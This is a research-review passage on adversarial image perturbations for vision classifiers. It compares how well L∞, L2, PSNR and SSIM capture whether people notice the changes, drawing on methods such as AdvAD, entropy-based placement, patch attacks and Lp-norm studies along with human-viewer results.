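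A more extreme version, AdvAD-X, reached a mean L∞ norm of 0.002 and a PSNR of 63.6 dB on ResNet-50. But Li and colleagues gave the unrounded images directly to the classifier. A norm of 0.002 is about half a brightness level, so rounding the images to save them as ordinary files would erase most of the perturbation.

Small perturbations are also less likely to work on another classifier. AdvAD images made for ResNet-50 fooled MobileNet-V2 18.3% of the time with 1,000 steps and 44.3% with ten, but using ten steps lowered the PSNR to 34.6 dB, close to that of ordinary PGD. AdvAD's average success rate against four adversarially trained networks was 75.3%, so the nearly perfect rates above apply only to ordinary networks.

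### Hiding changes in texture

Göpfert and colleagues allow larger changes but put them where people are less likely to notice them. For each pixel, their method counts how often each grey level occurs in the surrounding area and computes the entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is each level's share of the pixels in that area. An area with a single grey level has zero entropy, while one with 32 equally common levels has 5 bits. The attack then runs the basic iterative method, but changes only pixels whose local entropy is above a threshold.

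Restricting an attack to textured areas can make it harder to see, but it can also increase the L∞ norm because fewer pixels are available and each has to change more. When Göpfert and colleagues used a random pattern in place of entropy and cut the attack's total strength from 43% to 4% of its full value, the number of iterations rose from 14 to 86.

In one test, 35 participants each viewed 80 ImageNet photographs, with every original paired in turn with itself, an image from the basic iterative method, and an image from the entropy-based version. They saw each pair for five seconds, then said whether the images were identical. They called the entropy-based pairs identical more than half the time, and much more often than the pairs from the basic iterative method.

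The paper's claim that people did not perceive the entropy-based images as different from their originals is too strong. In its tests, participants called those pairs identical significantly less often than pairs that were identical, so the method greatly reduces visibility but doesn't remove it. Both attacks also aimed for 99% confidence in the target class, which takes a larger perturbation than just changing the label.

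Placement also matters in attacks that change only one patch of the image, though these fall outside the usual whole-image L∞ setting. *IAP* (2025) presents a method that chooses the patch's position and changes to make it less visible. In its study, 28 participants, all with a background in machine learning, picked out the altered image in 4.2% of pairs, compared with 94.5% for a PGD patch.

### Where the image measures mislead

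A program can compute PSNR and SSIM for thousands of images, but the two metrics sometimes rank attacks differently. On ResNet-50, PerC-AL had a better PSNR than SSAH (46.4 dB against 43.7 dB), but SSAH had a better SSIM (0.991 against 0.989) and a smaller L∞ norm (0.033 against 0.131). None of these metrics measures which attack's changes a person would be more likely to notice.

SSIM can also be high for images of different things. Sharif and colleagues found a score of 0.89 between pictures of two different animals, but only 0.77 between one of those pictures and a noisy copy of it. Swapping one actor's face for another's gave 0.95. A slightly rotated and shifted picture of a horse scored only 0.36 against the original, although the two look much alike.

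Another problem is that PSNR and SSIM compare an image with its original, which a viewer may not have. In the study by Liu and colleagues, PSNR had a rank correlation of −0.82 with detection when students could see the original, but only −0.48 when they saw single images. For SSIM, the correlation weakened from −0.77 to −0.50. For example, students noticed an Instagram-style colour filter with a PSNR of 12.6 dB in 98.6% of side-by-side pairs, but flagged it only 33% to 39% of the time when they couldn't see the original.

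*RAID* (2025), a test set of attacks on detectors of AI-generated images, reports a mean SSIM of 0.85 at 8/255, 0.63 at 16/255 and 0.47 at 32/255. *RAID* avoids calling any of these perturbations imperceptible, because a measure of distortion doesn't establish what people can see. The very high scores in the published comparisons for PGD-Imp and AdvAD make it likely that few people would notice the changes, but only a test with viewers could confirm it.

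### Whether L∞ suits an unnoticed change

In the study by Liu and colleagues, the L∞ norm of noise-like attacks had almost no correlation with how often students flagged single images after seeing reference images. The rank correlation was 0.05, compared with 0.75 for the L2 norm and −0.80 for PSNR. This comparison puts the L∞ norm at a disadvantage because most of these attacks had the same budget of 8/255, so their L∞ norms hardly differed. But it shows that attacks with equal L∞ norms can differ greatly in visibility. Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack was one of the hardest to notice, even though its average L∞ norm was slightly higher than FGSM's.

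In *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) studied norms between the standard ones. The Lp norm of a perturbation is (Σ|δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p), which gives the L2 norm at p = 2 and approaches the L∞ norm as p grows. On a linear classifier, the best perturbation for p above 1 changes pixel i in proportion to |gᵢ|^(1/(p−1)), where gᵢ is the pixel's slope, provided no pixel reaches the edge of its valid range. If one pixel has four times the slope of another, it changes 16 times as much at p = 1.5 and four times as much at p = 2. Under L∞, both change by the same amount.

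Duhme and colleagues looked for perturbations that are both sparse, with most of the change in a few pixels, and smooth, with little variation between neighbouring pixels. They attacked nine networks on four datasets using Lp norms with p from 1 to 2. To compare the norms at equal attack strength, they chose the budget for each p that cut accuracy to a third of its normal value. The best balance between sparsity and smoothness was at p between 1.3 and 1.5. The best p was around 1.3 for convolutional networks and usually higher for transformers.

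The experiments didn't test L∞, but by the paper's definitions, an FGSM perturbation that changes every pixel by the same amount scores zero on both sparsity measures, the lowest possible score. It is less clear whether it would also score badly on smoothness, because smoothness rose with p in the experiments and then levelled off at about 1.4. The experiments also had no human participants, and a sparse, smooth perturbation isn't necessarily hard to see. A few strongly changed pixels in a clear sky could be easier to see than faint noise across the whole picture.

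L∞ is therefore a reasonable choice for an attacker who wants to avoid notice if the limit is one or two brightness levels, because people miss almost all changes that small and no single spot can stand out. At 8/255 it is a poor choice, because the attack can change flat areas as much as textured ones, even when those changes contribute little to the misclassification. An L2 limit, or a separate limit for each pixel based on local texture, would probably hide the same attack better.
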